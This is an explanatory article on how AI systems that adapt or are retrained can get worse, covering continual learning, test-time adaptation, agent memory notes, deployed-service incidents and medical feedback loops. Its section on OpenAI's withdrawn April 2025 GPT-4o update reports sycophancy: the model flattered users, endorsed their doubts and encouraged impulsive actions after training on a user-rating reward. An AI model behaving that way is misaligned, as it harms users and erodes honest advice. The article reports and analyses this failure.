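A model on a laptop or phone may adapt to one need after another. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, simulated this with three models of about 1 billion parameters. A single LoRA adapter learned three tasks in sequence, from 500 examples each: classifying statements by central banks, answering science questions and solving arithmetic problems. The table shows average accuracy over three runs. The scores before any training are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

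| Model | Arithmetic before any training | Just before arithmetic training | Just after | All three tasks, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 34% | 14% | 40% → 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51% | 44% | 24% | 43% → 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 37% | 49% | 38% | 38% → 59% |

All three models got worse at arithmetic when they trained on arithmetic. The training examples contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to answer without working through the problem, as happened after training on short social-media posts. The paper does not test this explanation. Llama's arithmetic score fell by half, but its overall score rose.

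Paula and colleagues also checked whether KL divergence from the original model, measured on a fixed set of questions, could serve as a warning sign of decline. Across 18 checkpoints, accuracy was generally lower when KL was higher (correlation of −0.68). When the models learned the tasks in the opposite order, the correlation was only −0.29 and could have been due to chance. Qwen ended with a KL of 3.3 and a much better average score than it started with, so a high KL does not prove a decline.

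### Vision models that adapt to unlabelled images

Some vision models adapt while they work, without waiting for a nightly training phase. In test-time adaptation, a program updates a trained model on each batch of images it classifies, although nobody supplies the right answers. This can help when fog or a dirty lens makes the images look different from those in the original training set. A well-known method, Tent, makes the model more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions:

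entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each class. If the model gives 60% to "cat" and 40% to "dog", the entropy is 0.67, and at 90% and 10% it is 0.33. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so a model that gives 100% to "dog" for every image has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Self-generated rewards for language models have the same weakness.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023, *RDumb*) tested such methods on streams of distorted photographs in which one distortion gradually gave way to another. They counted a model as collapsed if it did worse than a frozen copy. Their streams had 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the earlier standard test. The table shows average accuracy for ResNet-50, a common image classifier.

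| Method | Earlier test | Longer streams, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Recalculating the average and spread of internal activity for each batch | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA (learning from a slowly changing copy) | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA (skipping uncertain and repetitive images) | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty on changing the weights) | 41.8% | 35.4% |
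| ETA with regular resets | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA was more than twice as accurate as the frozen copy on the earlier test, but it almost always gave the wrong answer on the longer streams. EATA kept working with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer, another type of network, it scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the frozen copy. The method that only recalculates the statistics never collapsed, probably because it trains no weights and so accumulates no errors from earlier batches.

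### Resets and fixed teachers

The last row of the table shows the simplest remedy. After every 1,000 updates, Press and colleagues restored the original weights and let the model adapt again. These resets sacrifice little accuracy because ETA reaches its best accuracy after about 200 updates and then declines more slowly than it improved. The exact timing hardly mattered in a separate test, where accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 updates and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Resets would sacrifice more in a system that improves slowly, such as Kongsilp's self-judged models, which took several days to reach their peak.

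A full reset also discards anything useful the model has learned. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model only when its predictions became unusually concentrated on a few classes. They restored only the layers nearest the output, which errors tend to corrupt first, and restored more layers when the predictions were more concentrated. They report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hardest version of the long streams. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) also found that continuously controlling the updates, as its method does, worked better than full resets made exactly when conditions changed.

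CoTTA relies on a different safeguard. Its model, the student, learns from the predictions of a second copy, the teacher, whose weights follow the student's slowly:

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

After 1,000 updates, the original weights still make up 37% of the teacher, but after 10,000 they make up less than 0.01%. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of weights that the student learned from earlier predictions, which may have been wrong.

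In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested this design without CoTTA's other safeguards. On one pass through a sequence of distorted images, the student scored 27.3%, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model. When the sequence repeated 20 times, the student's average fell to 7.9%. With a teacher whose weights never changed, it averaged 31.3% over the 20 repetitions. Much of that gain may come from recalculating internal statistics for each batch, which the networks also did. In the similar test by Press and colleagues, this recalculation gave 31.5%. With another training objective, a fixed teacher raised the average to 36.9%, so learning from a fixed teacher can improve scores beyond what recalculation achieves.

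### Notes that get worse as an agent rewrites them

A language-model agent can adapt by writing lessons from past tasks into a text memory and reading them before the next task. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a growing set of notes raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on three-step email tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%.

Repeatedly rewriting notes can reverse their benefit. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model then went through the puzzles repeatedly and updated its notes after each one, with the correct solutions in view. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of them. When it wrote notes on all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

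Choosing puzzles that the model had just solved inflates the starting score of 100%. In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues used 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once in ten runs without notes. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after the first round of updates and 38.5% after the tenth. This 20-point fall is a better estimate of the damage than the 47-point fall in the smaller test.

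The pattern also appeared in stronger models. The next table shows accuracy on puzzles of this kind for agents that could inspect, revise and delete their own notes.

| Model | No notes | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Two of the four ended with lower scores than they had without notes, one ended level, and one still scored higher. As in Lin's experiments, some of the drop from the peak may be due to chance.

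To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same material in the same order but restricted how it could update its notes.

| Update method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewriting existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adding notes, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting notes, without rewriting | 64.0% |
| Only adding notes, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeping the original records of each task | 76.6% |

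Banning rewriting raised the score by 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes as well raised it by another 20. Mistakes carried from old notes into new ones may therefore matter more than rewriting, which the paper calls the most damaging single step. The system did worse with even the best notes than with the original records, because the first summary had already lost useful details.

The notes often failed because they became too general. A lesson about moving an object could lose the condition under which it applied, and then mislead the agent on a task that required cleaning the object first. In WebShop, one note encouraged the agent to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying, and removing that note raised the agent's success rate.

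*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent whose text memory had a size limit. Without rewriting, the agent could recall only 14% of the tested material at the end, because the limit had removed most of what it had seen. With an accurate rewrite, it recalled 76%. When 40% of the passages contained altered details, recall fell to 60%. Under a tight limit, even a flawed summary can therefore preserve more than storing the original text until space runs out.

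Longer histories also create more chances to use outdated information. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), memory systems generally scored lower on quarterly histories than on weekly ones. One system's score on reasoning questions fell from 18 to 1. The longer histories contained more corrections and cancelled facts, which also made the questions harder, so the comparison does not isolate damage to the memory.

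Letting an agent check where its notes came from can partly protect its memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it, and traced 52% of the failures to a note the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. Its remedy links each note to the record of the task that produced it, so the agent can reread the record and correct the note. This reduced the rate of such failures from 6.5% to 4.5%. Some of these failures would occur anyway, because an agent run twice without memory does not always solve the same tasks.

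## What has been observed in deployed AI services

When a service gets worse, its developer can undo recent changes one at a time and see which reversal helps. Outsiders can only compare outputs, so the best-explained cases come from developers' own accounts, which outsiders can do little to check.

### Three product changes in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its work had worsened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

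| Change | In force | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that erased earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the new default of medium.

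A bug in Claude Code affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The program normally keeps the model's reasoning in its context so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the program deleted it again on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

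The third change was an instruction to the models to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

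None of these changes involved learning. The models' weights stayed the same, and programmers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API (its interface for other software) saw no decline. An outsider could have traced the fault to Claude Code by running the same tasks there and through the API. Without such a comparison, three changes that reached different users on different dates looked like one broad, erratic decline.

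### Faults in the servers

An earlier case shows that a fault can seriously affect some users while barely showing up in an average. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers.

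About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their next messages tended to go there too, so some people got several poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

Suppose a request normally succeeds 80% of the time, but only 40% of the time on the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall success rate falls by about 0.3 points. A test of 1,000 requests would miss this, because chance alone typically moves its score by 1.3 points. If 16% do, the overall rate falls by 6.4 points, which the same test would probably detect. In both cases, the success rate for a user stuck on the wrong server falls by 40 points.

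The other two bugs interfered with how the model chose the next token. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, in software that translates the model's code for Google's chips, could exclude the most probable token. Anthropic admits that it relied too much on noisy tests, and says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

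The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot verify that, but the post-mortem shows that a model with fixed weights can give worse answers for weeks without anyone intending it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a different kind of case because training had changed the model itself. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic: it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

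A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the reinforcement learning behind such updates combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

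Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If one new signal gets a quarter of the total weight, the frank answer still wins:

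0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

If both new signals get a quarter each, the flattering answer wins:

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5

Someone who tested each signal separately would have approved both.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This trial had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both recorded whether people liked the answers. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company released the new version because of the trial results and later called this the wrong decision.

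This is the clearest of the commercial cases in which training with a proxy reward made a model worse at what its developer wanted. It isn't evidence that GPT-4o lost skills such as mathematics or coding, which the tests did cover. OpenAI trained a separate version and then released it, so the model did not deteriorate by learning continuously from its users. The exact cause remains uncertain because OpenAI did not publish results for versions with only one of the changes. Its account of how the changes combined is a plausible reconstruction. OpenAI had kept the previous version, so it could restore the old behaviour in about a day.

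### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

OpenAI explained what it had changed in the GPT-4o case, but in 2023, when many people believed that GPT-4 had become worse, it denied having degraded the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered through its API. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

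All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, although neither can tell primes from non-primes. The drop in GPT-4's score could therefore mean that it had lost a skill or only that its usual guess had changed.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study. They gave the models 500 non-prime numbers, each the product of two primes above 30 so that no shortcut would work. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed that it was not. The March version often listed the right divisors to try and then, without doing the divisions, said that none of them worked. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that all four models were equally bad at the task and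 that only their behaviour had changed, probably through fine-tuning.

Their objection to the programming test was similar. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had counted a program as successful only if it ran exactly as the model delivered it. The model's June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks, which made them fail. A later version of the study removed the marks, reran the programs and added new tests, some of which appear in the table.

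| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising primes (every number prime) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Programs that work as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that work without the extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Counting "happy numbers", told to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers", not told to | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
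| Questions answered through a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The correction reverses the programming result, with the June version writing more correct programs than the March version. In the search agent test, formatting counted against the March version instead. GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but did not write it in the format the agent's software expected, so the software rejected it.

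The result on happy numbers is harder to dismiss. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) The instruction to reason step by step raised the March version's score by 56.6 points but the June version's by only 3.2. Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March version. The June version had apparently stopped responding to a prompt that used to produce careful work. That fits a skill that has become harder to elicit better than one that training has erased, but nobody tested whether other prompts would restore the old score. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the distinction is little comfort to a user whose way of working no longer produces good results.

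The study showed that a service could change a great deal in three months under the same name, but not that it had lost capability in general. OpenAI had not disclosed enough for anyone to say which change in training caused each result. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), who doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

### Judges who become harder to please

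Willison suspected that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. Testing this requires people to keep judging models that don't change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found a record of such judgments in Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

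The analysis covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It includes only pairs of models from a set of 106 with fixed versions, either dated releases or models with published weights. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. This share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose for all 14 pairs that received many votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

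In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. These could both happen if voters' standards rose. For example, a voter who rates two answers 6 and 7 out of 10 would pick the second if their minimum standard were 5, but would reject both if it were 8, even though they still preferred the second.

Harder questions could produce the same pattern, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts. The rise was still 1.57 points a month, and it was 1.30 for easy English prompts alone. They also compared voters with themselves. Among the roughly 24,500 they could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere.

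After these checks, a change in the judges is the most likely explanation for most of the rise, but it is not certain. The records don't include the text of prompts or answers, so questions may have become harder in ways the labels don't capture. The records also identify voters by internet address, which several people may share. The data end in August 2024 and cannot show whether the judges raised their standards or read more closely.

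Newer models on the site were much better overall. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of comparisons in which voters rejected both answers rose from 19.4% to 20.6% over the period. The ratings of a product that stayed the same during those months would have fallen.

An online poll is much weaker evidence than these votes. Suppose 1,000 of a forum's 10,000 visitors think Google's Gemini has become worse. The forum runs an open poll, in which a fifth of those 1,000 vote but only one in fifty of the others do. The poll then records 200 votes for "worse" and 180 against, a 53% majority for a view that 10% of the visitors hold. A random sample would remove this bias, but the respondents would still know which product they were judging, would have used different versions and settings, and would be comparing today's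 answers with their memory of old ones. The result would measure dissatisfaction with Gemini rather than a change in what it can do.

Complaints are still useful. In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed faults that the company's tests had missed, and their detailed reports helped engineers find them. But the company found the first complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. A rise in complaints is a good reason to start testing, and specific examples are more useful for finding the fault than the number of unhappy users.

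### Medical models that change their own evidence

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate risks such as death or kidney failure. If a model's warning leads doctors to save a patient, the hospital's records will show a patient who looked very ill and survived. A model retrained on those records may learn that such patients are in little danger.

Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of symptoms would die without extra treatment, and the treatment halves their risk. A model raises an alarm for any risk above 30%, so these patients get the treatment and 20% die. After retraining on that outcome, the model puts their risk at 20% and raises no alarm. The patients then go without the extra treatment, and 40% die. The next retraining restores the alarm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, calls this switching back and forth "oscillation". It also describes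 how retraining after successful treatment leads a model to underestimate the danger to patients who may not receive it.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, warned that nobody knew how doctors' reactions to an imperfect model would affect it over time. The most detailed figures come from a simulation by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, which used the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, and simulated doctors using it in the next. They then changed some of the recorded outcomes to what might have happened if doctors had used the model, and retrained it.

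In the simulation with the lowest rate of prevention, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted. After one retraining, the model's chance of ranking a patient who died above one who survived was 0.74, compared with 0.82 if nobody had acted on its predictions. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, there were 730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 560 (a specificity of 0.27 instead of 0.44).

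Successful treatment explains only part of the lost specificity. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged safe would die because doctors neglected them, and this assumption may account for much of the loss. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would ordinarily die. The model flags 90 of them, and preventing 5% of those deaths saves four or five patients. The model also correctly judges 396 of the 900 survivors safe, so neglect adds about four deaths. These new deaths are among patients who looked healthy, so a model that has to flag 90% of all deaths must raise many more alarms to include them.

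ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the journal version of the work, a model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining. A new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% if the hospital had previously used a model for kidney injury, because preventing kidney injuries also prevents some deaths. The same article mentions a decline that hospitals did observe during the first wave of COVID-19, when the pattern of alerts for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) changed and one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off. That decline was caused by a change in the patients rather than by learning.

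A model can also appear to get worse without being retrained. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated doctors who acted on a published hospital model's warnings and prevented some of the harm. The more often they succeeded, the lower the model scored, even though it had not changed, because each prevented death or complication counted as a false alarm. A hospital that relied on the score might replace a model that was saving lives, or make it worse by retraining it on the misleading outcomes.

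The opposite error is also possible. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, involving a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model predicts that patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant have a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves the machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts a survival rate of zero. Its accuracy looks excellent, although some of the patients might have lived with the machine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses such cases mathematically and finds that a model can stay accurate while its use does harm, and that a fall in its ability to rank patients by risk may be a sign that the model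 is helping.

The evidence for these loops comes mainly from simulations, theory and invented examples, but the conditions for them exist in practice. SPARRA, a model used in Scotland, predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* discusses the problem for the model's fourth version, because family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might act on them. The concern is about the data for the fourth version, not a measured decline in the third.

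### What an outside observer would need

To tell whether a service has declined, an observer needs a fixed set of tests, with the same prompts and scoring each time. The tests should include cases with different right answers, which the prime-number test lacked, and the observer should keep the full outputs so that formatting can be separated from correctness later. The set also has to be large, with about 2,900 independent questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%. Giving both versions the same questions reduces that number, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out.

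The observer also needs dated versions such as gpt-4-0314, which refers to one release, because a general product name may refer to a new model next week. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months, which is too short for a long study. Even a dated version can behave differently if the company changes its instructions, reasoning effort or servers, so the observer should record every visible setting. For models with published weights, the observer can avoid these problems by running a copy on private hardware.

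The third requirement is a frozen copy as the baseline. For a product with a memory, a new account with the memory switched off is a close substitute. Frozen models can also be used to correct for changes in human judges. In the Chatbot Arena data, 17 of 18 frequently judged models appeared to be getting significantly worse. For each model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that change from the model's results. With this correction, the average rise in rejections fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

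In a hospital, comparing a live model with a frozen copy is not enough to tell whether it has become less capable, because the live model's warnings change the patient outcomes used to score both. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials in which randomly chosen wards or hospitals work without the model, so that their records show what happens to patients when nobody sees the predictions. Such trials are slow and expensive, and can be unethical.

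With all of this, an outsider could show that a service had become worse and by how much. To show that learning was the cause, the outsider would also need to know what the company had changed. Users saw both Claude Code and GPT-4o suddenly behave worse, and only the companies' own records showed that training was involved in GPT-4o's sycophancy but not in Claude Code's faults.
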